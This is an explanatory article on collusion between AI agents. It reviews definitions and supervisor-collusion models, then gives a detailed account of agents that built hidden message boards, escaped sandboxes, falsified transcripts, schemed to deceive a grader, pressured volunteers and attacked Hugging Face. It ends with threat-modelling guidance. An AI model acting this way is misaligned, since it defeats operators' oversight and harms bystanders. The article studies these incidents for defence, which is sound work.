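# Collusion between AI agents: how it arises and how to assess the threat

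## What counts as collusion between AI agents

Collusion between AI agents is cooperation between two or more AI systems that serves an aim their operator did not intend, or that defeats a control the operator relies on. Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion between humans, mostly in firms that agree to keep prices high. Collusion between AI agents became a practical worry once companies began to run many agents side by side. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used what Redwood Research calls an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

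An agent here is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, usually over many steps, to reach a goal someone gave it. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task and limits. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a multi-agent system as a setting where two or more autonomous agents interact, possibly with private information, with shared or separate objectives, and with the ability to adapt over time.

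A software company might run two agents, one that writes changes to its product and one that reviews them. The reviewing agent reads each change, runs a slow security test on it, and approves it or sends it back. Only approved changes reach customers. The reviewing agent is a control, meaning any barrier, rule or check that an operator relies on. A threat model for this system is a structured account of who could cause harm, by what route, against which control, and how likely and how bad the harm would be. One entry might be that the coding agent submits a change with a security flaw, the reviewing agent approves it, and customers' data leaks. This entry doesn't specify why the reviewing agent approved the change. It may have missed the flaw, obeyed an instruction planted by an outsider, or been helping the coding agent, and each of these causes needs a different fix.

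### Three definitions and a case that divides them

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They contrast it with two failures in which the operator wanted cooperation and did not get it. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In one example, one model was trained on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem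 as models get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of collusion, which greater ability may make worse.

Human definitions of collusion usually ask for more: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at somebody's expense. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, kept only the last of these. Their reasons, as Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) give them in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, are that the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and that nobody should have to assume that an artificial system has intentions. The formal setting is a game over several stages in which each player sees only part of the situation. Let π be one joint policy, that is, a rule of behaviour for every player, let π′ be another, and let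 U^i(π) be player i's payoff under π. Take a group C of at least two colluders and a separate group V of at least one victim. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

U^j(π′) > U^j(π) for every j in C, and U^i(π′) < U^i(π) for every i in V.

It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Whether behaviour counts as collusive depends on the choice of the baseline, π. For example, high prices are collusive relative to a competitive market but not relative to a market with even higher prices.

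Sydney Von Arx and three other investigators, who found some 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, use "collude" more loosely. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 2026), the word describes agents that work together to do better on their task by means their developers had not intended.

Now suppose the coding agent writes a comment, in a file both agents can read, saying that the security test takes an hour and always passes. The reviewing agent reads the comment and stops running the test. The coding agent finishes more work as a result, but the reviewing agent gains nothing because the company does not score it on speed.

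By Hammond and colleagues' definition, this is collusion because the company did not want the agents to cooperate in this way. Under the formal definition it is not, because only one of the two agents is better off and the company, which bears the loss, is not a player in the game. Adding the company as a player would meet the requirement for a victim, but the reviewing agent would still gain nothing. The wiki investigators' wording is hard to apply because only one agent gets the unintended advantage on a task. A definition that requires secrecy, such as the one in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), excludes the case because the comment is in plain view.

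The flaw ships either way, so an operator has good reason not to judge collusion by secrecy or the agents' payoffs. Rose and colleagues add that it is unclear whether language models have coherent payoffs, and that no agent was worse off in the Hugging Face attack, where the victim was a third party. Under their definition, agents collude when they have communicated, if only by observing one another's past actions, and then take actions that an outside party counts as harmful.

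The formula is also too broad. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines an agent that tries to break into a data centre. A monitoring model catches it and alerts a human auditor, who shuts it down. The monitor and the auditor both gain at the agent's expense, so on a literal reading they have colluded against it. The essay concludes that the word expresses only somebody's disapproval. One commenter objected that every dictionary defines collusion as a secret agreement. The author replied that friends who secretly plan a birthday party do not collude, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely tried to hide from people, but this had not stopped anyone from calling it collusion.

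The essay is right that the meaning of "collusion" depends on someone's wishes, but this is less of a problem than it might seem, as long as we specify whose wishes count. In a system with an operator, the standard is what the operator intended. The operator has to write those intentions down beforehand, or else every verdict of collusion will rest on hindsight.

### What resembles collusion

Permitted teamwork can involve the same acts as collusion. Agents that build software together routinely leave each other comments, and developers train them to do so. Whether a comment is teamwork or collusion can't be determined from the comment alone, but it can be determined by comparing the agent's behavior with its written task. The reviewing agent was assigned to run the test but stopped doing so. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* includes this comparison in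 its definition, under which an agent colludes when it departs from its assigned role "as a result of interaction with other agents".

The words "as a result of interaction" distinguish collusion from correlated failure, in which two checks fail on the same cases because they share weaknesses. If the same underlying model powers both agents, the reviewing agent may overlook the mistakes that the coding agent tends to make. An investigator can test for this by giving the same flawed code to a fresh reviewing agent that has had no contact with the coding agent or its files. If the fresh agent approves the code as often as the original reviewer did, shared weaknesses are enough to explain the result. If it approves less often, the original reviewer's contact with the coding agent explains the difference. Rose and colleagues include a similar causal condition in the strict version of their definition,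 which requires that the harmful action would not have happened without the communication. They drop this condition in practice because investigators often cannot rerun events.

In a harder case in between, described by Hammond and colleagues, an agent facing a near-copy of itself may reason that the copy will choose as it does, and may cooperate for that reason without communicating. Cutting the communication channel between the agents would not reveal this. One could instead keep the code the same and vary what the reviewing agent believes about its author. If the reviewer is lenient only when it believes the author is a copy, the leniency does not come from a shared blind spot. It might still come from a simple preference for familiar work, so the result would be suggestive at best.

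An agent that an outsider has compromised can pass harmful instructions to other agents, and the whole group may then misbehave together. Hammond and colleagues classify such infections under network effects and security, not collusion. The sign of infection is that the misbehaviour traces back to one entry point, with later agents mostly repeating the instructions they received. Isolating the infected agent and resetting the rest should stop the misbehaviour. If it resumes after the reset, even though the planted text is gone, infection no longer explains it.

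The last look-alike is a single outside attacker who runs several agents, for example to flood a platform with false posts. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* counts such central control as explicit collusion. The effect on the platform may well be the same, but the attacker is the agents' operator, and the agents do what their operator intends. Evidence of a common controller would be shared accounts or payment details, near-identical starting instructions, and joint action with no messages or visible adjustment among the agents. The remedy is to find and block the attacker, because changing how the agents interact would achieve little.

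### Who loses, and how the agents coordinate

Collusion can harm the operator, the operator's customers or other agents. When the agents on the German wiki pooled their answers, they harmed the operator, because the results of the task no longer measured what each agent could do alone. Customers lose when pricing programs collude to keep prices high. Other agents lose when, for example, buying and selling agents on a marketplace promote one another and honest sellers' agents get fewer orders. Bystanders such as Hugging Face belong to none of these groups, so a threat model should list attacks on them separately.

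Collusion may be open, tacit or hidden. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* draws a similar division for markets, between cartels formed in ordinary language, coordination learned from behaviour, and concealed messages. Open collusion leaves text that anyone with access can read. In tacit collusion, agents respond to each other's actions without a stated agreement, so the evidence has to come from outcomes. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations shared a local market, which Hammond and colleagues take as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude. Hidden collusion uses messages that look innocent. These categories can overlap, because a changed price, or a file that one agent edits and another later opens, can carry as much information as a sentence. Hammond and colleagues doubt that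 the traditional distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will hold for agents that communicate so differently from people.

The petrol case also does not fit the definition neatly. A station's owner may be happy with the higher margin but, as far as anyone knows, did not tell the program to coordinate with the rival station. If the owners had given their programs that instruction, the programs would be tools of an ordinary cartel.

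Collusion does not require malice, self-awareness or an explicit plan. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other's price, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Nobody was harmed, but the episode shows that mutual adjustment can push prices to extremes without anyone designing it to. Language models can state a plan but often do not. In one environment where Rose and colleagues found that collusion emerged without instruction, the agents put the coordination into words in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The agents may have had a plan in the other 227, but an assessor who waits for a stated plan would miss nearly all of these episodes.

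### Supervisors who side with the supervised

The worry that inspectors may collude with the people they inspect is much older than AI agents. Tirole modelled it with three parties in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that preceded his 1986 article on the subject. A principal, such as a factory owner, wants a worker to make sound pieces but cannot tell which are faulty in time to adjust the worker's pay. The principal therefore hires a supervisor to sample the pieces and report faults. This works well as long as every payment is in the open, because the supervisor receives a fixed wage and has no reason to lie, so the worker's pay can depend on the report.

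Tirole then lets the supervisor and the worker exchange favours that the principal cannot see. Each reported fault costs the worker money, so the worker will give up part of that money for a more favourable report, and both gain. In the simplest version, the reports become worthless whatever the principal pays, so the principal has no reason to hire a supervisor. The supervisor is still of some use if the principal can observe another sign of quality. As evidence, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers.

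*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two bargains within this model. The supervisor may inspect and then misreport, or may accept a favour in advance and stop inspecting. The reviewing agent that stops running its test resembles the second bargain, and the log would show a missing test rather than a false result. The analogy is limited because Tirole's supervisor needs some hidden reward, while an AI reviewer might help a coding agent without payment, for instance because both pursue the same goal.

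Eric Drexler brought the question to AI design in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he proposed building advanced AI as many specialised services and argued that designers can prevent collusion among them. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani and colleagues tested an ability that hidden collusion would need. One model had to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that a second model could recover it while an equally capable overseer read the same text. Hammond and colleagues report that GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability, and that success rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are old, so the figures don't show what current models can do. The finding that models had this skill without special training has held up, and Rose and colleagues cite work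 from 2026 in which language models with access to coding tools implemented secure forms of such concealment.

A control in which one AI system checks another is vulnerable to collusion because it depends on the two not cooperating. Suppose that 2% of the coding agent's changes contain a serious flaw and that the reviewing agent approves 10% of the flawed ones. Then one change in 500 (0.02 × 0.10) is both flawed and approved. If the reviewing agent starts to approve everything the coding agent sends, the rate rises to one in 50, the same as with no reviewer. It may rise further if the coding agent becomes less careful once its changes are no longer rejected. Hammond and colleagues see the same dependence in adversarial training, where one model searches for inputs that make another fail, and in scalable oversight, where AI systems help people supervise work that people cannot check unaided.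 They also note that developers test AI systems in isolation. A company that tested its reviewing agent on planted flaws, with no coding agent present, would measure the 10% correctly but learn nothing about how the two agents behave together.

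## What happened when isolated agents found each other

The Hugging Face attack is the most fully documented case of collusion between AI agents so far. It grew out of a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well its models could break into software. OpenAI put each agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and did not intend the agents to communicate. But between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

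OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own account the same day. METR had sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI's offices for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

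### Message boards before July

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for two months by then. The company stored software on a server running a program called Artifactory so that agents could install tools without internet access. Many agents shared one login to the server. On May 12, during a training run, one agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on the server asking for an upload. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. According to OpenAI, this required no security flaw because the shared login already let them write to the server.

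Nobody had built the server as a channel, which is any means by which one agent's output can reach another, but it had become one. By May 26, agents had used information from the bulletin board to get onto the internet. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the server. METR read the transcript of the agent believed to have done this first. In it, the agent discovers that others with different tasks are running the board and trying to help one another. OpenAI staff saw parts of this activity at the time, but the people in charge of incident response did not grasp its importance.

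The agents' traffic brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline and started a rebuilt one at 01:16 UTC on July 6, wiping the old messages. OpenAI also withdrew the shared login and blocked the routes the agents had misused. Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI dates the first message on the new server to 16:01 on July 8, about 63 hours after the rebuild and less than a day after the first agents in METR's data started running. Agents had written the old notes as files, but they wrote the new ones as the names of folders, which any agent that could install packages could create.

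OpenAI attributes the quick return to the models' training. It had trained them while the earlier board was running, and some agents had earned rewards in training after using improvised channels. The rebuild removed the messages and one way of posting them, but it didn't change the models.

### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the flag. The test's creators did not intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that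 a model had solved.

Frustration with an impossible task may not explain all of that difference. Agents that fail to solve their task keep working after the others have stopped, so they have more time to explore their surroundings. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board the longer it let them reason.

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that its assigned flaw was useless. It had also noticed other agents fetching packages from the same server, and reasoned that some of them might have the same or a related task. At about 23:00 on July 8 it created a folder whose name asked for ideas. After three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 had posted 1,953. A smaller board had already existed for about five hours, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. It also did not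 seem to realise that it had started the main board, since it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that eventually used the board were a small minority, at most 6% if the total was 20,000 or more. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual filters against hacking switched off.

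Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking in. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and by METR's account an agent could have got a perfect score just by handing in the flag. Most of the work on the board over the following days, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into learning about or deceiving the supposed grader.

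The agents called an agent "poisoned" if the flag had already appeared in its transcript, because they expected the imagined grader to notice and disqualify it. Poisoned agents thought they had little left to lose.

This led to three large projects: attempts to swap the program the agents had to attack for an easier one, to falsify their transcripts, and to tamper with the grading. Each had partial results. For example, the agents learned to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the alterations were small, obvious tests. By July 13, none of the projects had produced a general way past the supposed grader.

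The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On July 9 PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there that seemed to contain records of earlier runs on a similar test, and it asked on the board for login details. The next morning another agent, 38148c, found and posted credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early on July 11 the same agent found a weakness that exposed internal files on a Hugging Face server. After a second agent reproduced the result, hundreds stopped their other work to join the attack. The share of agents on the board who were involved soon rose from about 20% to over 90%. They joined mainly because they hoped to learn about the grader, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

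At around 16:00 that day, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine. OpenAI reports that the agents went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Much of the traffic passed through a machine the agents had broken into on July 9, which an unrelated customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider.

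At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all of the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. The remaining agents continued the attack until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until July 20.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found stolen keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Shared state, meaning files, caches or services that several agents can read or change, can therefore connect agents that are never active at the same time.

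### How the group organised itself

The board had no owner and anyone could post under any name, but the agents soon settled on conventions. Each chose a handle, usually based on its task number, and METR could trace nearly every message it checked to one consistent agent. Messages began with "zz", which put them at the top of the list, followed by a label such as question, answer or urgent. Agents that discovered they had the same task formed teams. The table gives METR's counts for the main practices up to July 13. One message can fall under several headings.

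| Device | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed messages | Reaching one named agent | 24,778 messages |
| Mailboxes | Keeping an agent's messages in one folder | 19,504 messages |
| File transfers | Passing on code and notes in pieces | 5,161 files |
| Coordination notices | Dividing work and protecting shared resources | 3,810 messages |
| Automated logs | Recording when environments reset | 1,547 messages |
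| Signatures | Proving who wrote a message | 429 messages |
| Delayed reports | Sending information after an agent's run had ended | 351 messages |

Mailboxes show how a convention could spread without anyone imposing it. An agent set up the first one on the evening of July 9 because the full list of messages had become too long to read comfortably. It announced the mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and received a dozen messages, mostly from agents with the same task. Several hours after that, an agent looked into a third mailbox and copied the arrangement. The copying agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

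Leadership arose in a similar way. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself to PHASEONE10841, which sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate and "not own everything", and it went on to send hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received a task that traced back to it. It was never the only leader, and other agents, including JAN183411, coordinated the Hugging Face attack.

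Agents protected shared resources by naming an owner and posting notices such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. In one team, only one agent was allowed to write to a stored file that the others depended on. The file disappeared and its owner did not answer. A teammate with a backup looked up how long another agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

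A veto could also restrain the group. One agent came across email credentials and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent, but 38148c refused, saying this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. The first agent obeyed. But 38148c had itself found the credentials and the weakness that opened the attack on Hugging Face, so the group's rules evidently did not follow the operator's.

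Signing messages was the last practice the agents adopted. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to publish cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents had done so by the end of the day. The signatures helped only if readers checked them, and METR found one agent that considered verifying a signature but ran the accompanying script without doing so.

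The most striking part of the organisation was the use of volunteers for experiments too dangerous for an agent that still hoped to pass. For instance, an agent had to disable the program it had been given to find out whether the server would supply an easier one. If the server did not, the agent could not get its program back and would almost certainly fail. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that were poisoned or nearly out of budget. One agent gave a volunteer permission on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another pressed an agent that had promised to take part and then stalled, telling it that its run was worthless while the result could help hundreds. The stalling agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the others and decided to keep its promise, though METR could not confirm that it carried out the test.

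Volunteers also helped the group learn about the grading, which no agent could observe alone because each one shuts down once it submits its answer. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board afterwards. After many false alarms, and with help from about a dozen other agents, a volunteer's program reported part of the command that started the grader. The agent that had proposed the idea removed its own program minutes before submitting because it decided the risk of failing was too high.

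### Where the coordination broke down

The agents formed theories quickly and were often wrong. Their environments sometimes crashed and reset to an earlier state, and the agents hoped a reset would load the easier programs they had prepared. One agent urged another to provoke a reset. The second agent announced its attempt and never posted again, and within about ten minutes others warned everyone not to repeat it.

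The group then blamed the resets on a memory shortage, until it found too many cases in which memory was plentiful. Another agent declared that resets came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next one at a stated time, but no reset came. A later forecast, based on the gap between two large waves of resets, was also wrong, and several agents had already hurried their plans because of it. One agent improved matters by building an automatic log of when resets occurred, which gave the group some reliable information about how they worked.

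Other false beliefs lasted longer. The successor hoped that Hugging Face's machines might host the programs the agents had to attack. METR found no reason to think so, and the agents that the successor sent to look found no connection. The belief about the grader did the most damage, and nobody on the board corrected it. It came from a reasonable reading of a published paper. Newcomers heard it from agents already there, as the successor did from PHASEONE10841, so the hundreds of agents talking to each other did not form their opinions independently.

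The rules for shared files failed too. One agent found that someone had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD notice, which meant a job about to start would run the wrong code. It suspected a reckless or malicious peer and rushed to reverse the change. Another agent put a risky proposal to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and treated the silence as consent.

It is hard to tell how much the organisation accomplished. METR believes the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run. It also says that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and those agents may have overstated how impressive the teamwork was. The message counts are more reliable than the stories about individual agents, but a count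 of assignments doesn't show how many agents carried them out.

### The agents on a public wiki

Nine days after the two reports, researchers working with the Nightingale Collective published roughly 18,000 wiki posts by OpenAI's agents on collusion.wiki. The agents had the harmless task of looking up answers on the web, usually to five questions in a row, with plenty of time for the first and only short periods for the rest. OpenAI had let them read websites but not write to them, yet they found a way to write anyway. Most of their posts went to DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

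The first successful post on the wiki dates from May 24, and for three weeks the agents mainly stored useful links. On June 16 traffic jumped, and agents began to address each other directly, ask for answers and pool results. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 self-chosen names, though an agent may have used more than one. On June 19 an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and it made a backup whose title began with ZZZ. The next day an agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

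The posts stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a few in early July. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI had first visited the site the day before, so the researchers infer that the company intervened. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers have since found traces elsewhere, and Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional sites.

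The evidence from the wiki is more limited than METR's because it includes only the agents' public posts, not their private reasoning. The researchers think these agents were separate from the Hugging Face attackers, partly because OpenAI had given the wiki agents web access, whereas the attackers had to break out of a sandbox to get it. If so, OpenAI's agents developed the same practice in at least two places, and in one of them the task had nothing to do with hacking.

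### Separate runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, between July 25 and July 28. It was testing seven models as agents tasked with breaking into two simulated networks, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

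Most of this was not collusion. The worst case involved only one agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code.

Separate runs did communicate, however. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials there, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. AISI calls this collaboration, but its public summary describes no reply to the agent that left the messages. Information seems to have travelled only from earlier runs to later ones. That can still be collusion under Rose and colleagues' definition, under which observing past actions counts as communication.

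The messages may also have crossed from one company's model to another's. Noqta, a secondary source, reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol run used an access token that another agent had left exposed. Mythos 5 took all the other unsanctioned actions, so the agent that exposed the token was probably an Anthropic model. If so, an operator can't prevent this kind of cooperation just by mixing models from different developers.

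As at OpenAI, the difficulty of the task played a part. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI saw similar behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole cause.

### The dispute over what the events mean

OpenAI describes the July incident as "an outlier scenario". In its view, unsolvable tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided in a test that lacked the safeguards its customers get. When OpenAI repeated the test, it found that using the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But it also calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and expects human attackers to use such groups deliberately.

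Cotra and her fellow investigators put more weight on what the agents did for one another, such as risking their own runs and continuing an attack that many of them knew to be out of bounds. They also differ from OpenAI on the facts. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the grader. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found altered output in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if OpenAI's statement refers only to training, but if it also covers July, the two accounts conflict on whether an operator can trust its own records.

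METR takes no position on whether the incident was an outlier. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover any wider pattern of similar incidents or how the behaviour arose in training. However, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised boards since at least May.

Critics start from that earlier history. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models still in training built a board to share ways of cheating, though they weren't in a hacking test that could excuse it, and that OpenAI then trained them on that basis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the wiki proves that a completely harmless task can lead to the same conduct. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), he also accuses OpenAI of having known about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack and kept quiet, and argues that disclosure should be compulsory. The visits from OpenAI's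 addresses in June support the claim that it knew, but they don't show how well the visitors understood what they saw. OpenAI has since agreed that such incidents call for more transparency.

Parts of Mowshowitz's history are less certain. He calls the wiki the true first message board, but the first successful post on DSEwiki came 12 days after the first note on the package server. Agents had tried to edit another public wiki on May 11, so an earlier board may still be found. He also traces the "zz" prefix to the wiki. METR's simpler explanation is that the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

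The word "outlier" fits the attack on Hugging Face better than it fits the message boards. The attack depended on a hacking test with its safeguards removed, large budgets and a chance find of exposed credentials. Boards and shared notes appeared during ordinary training, in a web-lookup task and in another organisation's test of a rival company's model. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level while the more serious kinds had risen sharply. OpenAI also reports a hundredfold reduction in attacks on infrastructure, but that figure does not show how often agents under the same safeguards would start or join a message board.

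## Mapping the agents, the channels and the controls that depend on separation

OpenAI's agents left each other notes on its package server for two months, though OpenAI had not built the server as a communication channel. Anyone assessing the threat of collusion should begin by looking for such channels. The assessor lists the agents and their powers, then every channel between them, then every control, and marks the controls that work only if certain agents do not cooperate. The assessor can estimate how likely the agents are to cooperate afterwards. Starting with likelihood may lead the assessor to leave out combinations that seem far-fetched, and few people would have predicted that agents would recruit volunteers for "permadeath".

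Suppose the software company from the earlier example expands its two agents into a team of eight. A planner splits an engineer's request into tasks and labels each one routine or sensitive. Four coders write the code. A reviewer tests each change and approves or rejects it. A monitor reads the other agents' logs and alerts an engineer to any forbidden action. A deployment agent releases approved changes to customers.

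### What each agent can do

In this team, only the deployment agent can log in to the live system, which holds the customers' records. Each coder can change its own working copy of the code and visit a few approved websites. The planner can give the coders instructions, and the reviewer's approval lets a change into the product.

The assessor should identify these powers from the permission settings, because an agent's title can mislead. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a verifier, meant only to check other agents' work, that starts carrying out tasks because it has inherited the permissions to do so.

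The list should also show which login each agent uses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own identity. The four coders may be copies of one design, but each has its own context and acts separately. The company may be unable to tell which coder wrote a file if all four share a login, as many of OpenAI's agents did.

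An agent without a permission can also get around that limit by sending a request to an agent that has it, if the second agent assumes somebody has authorised the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. None of the coders can access the live system, but a coder that can send messages to the deployment agent might get it to act on the coder's behalf. The assessor should therefore record whose requests each agent will act on, as well as what the agent can do itself.

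Agents that other agents create are easy to miss. Some coding products already start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. If each of the four coders started two helpers, the team would have 16 members. Outsiders' agents are also easy to miss. If the planner reads customers' bug reports, some may come from customers' agents, which the company does not control.

### What counts as a channel

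The quickest way to find channels is to go through the files, services and logs and write down who can change each one and who reads it. For example, suppose the coders and the reviewer share a build cache, a store of already processed code that saves them from repeating work. Each of the five can read what the other four have written, so the cache creates 20 one-way channels, which would all stay open even if the company removed every messaging tool.

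Permitted messages are those sent through channels the company set up on purpose, such as the planner's instructions to the coders. They are the easiest to log, but they can still carry something the company did not intend, for instance a coder's assurance to the reviewer that a slow test always passes.

Shared state is easier to overlook. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name suggesting an export of 93 contacts, instead of saying that there was no list. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it did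 not exist.

The agents could also talk in a group chat, so the case does not prove that the file alone would have been enough. The agents also did not collude, since they shared a mistake and defeated no control. But the name of an empty file changed what several agents did for days, and a file that can spread a false belief can also spread a plan. The belief spread even though the agents came from different developers.

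Outside services include any website or online tool that two agents can reach. Agents used both the public wiki and GitHub this way in 2026. An assessor should allow for the possibility that an agent with read-only permission can write to a site, because OpenAI's agents found a way to do so. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation fully controls only its internal links. It can govern links to a partner's agents by contract, but it may have no say over an agent on the open web. The company in the example could wipe its own build cache immediately, but it would have to ask a website's owner to delete a message left on the site.

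Work products that another agent reads are the hardest channels to eliminate. The reviewer cannot review code without reading it, including the comments and test names. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an agent whose confident wording biases a verifier into approving faulty work. Monitoring creates the same kind of channel. The monitor reads the logs of the seven other agents, so each of them can send it text.

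Permitted text can also contain hidden content. Language models have shown a measurable ability to conceal messages from an overseer, as in the GPT-4 experiment by Motwani and colleagues. The map only needs to mark every channel that carries free text as one where this is possible. Even a complete log of such a channel may not reveal everything the agents told each other.

Some channels fit more than one of these descriptions, such as a code comment, which is a work product that also sits in a shared file. Choosing the right description matters less than listing the channel and noting who can write to it, who can read it, how long the contents last and whether the company keeps a record. A third agent can also link two others, for example when the planner turns one coder's progress note into an instruction for another.

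A company may have such connections without planning a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives and found that companies rarely connect agents deliberately, but that agents working for different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

### Which controls need the agents to stay apart

Organisations have long divided duties so that no one person can both start and approve an important action. Reid and colleagues recommend extending this practice to AI agents. For each control, the assessor should ask whether it would still work if the agents involved colluded.

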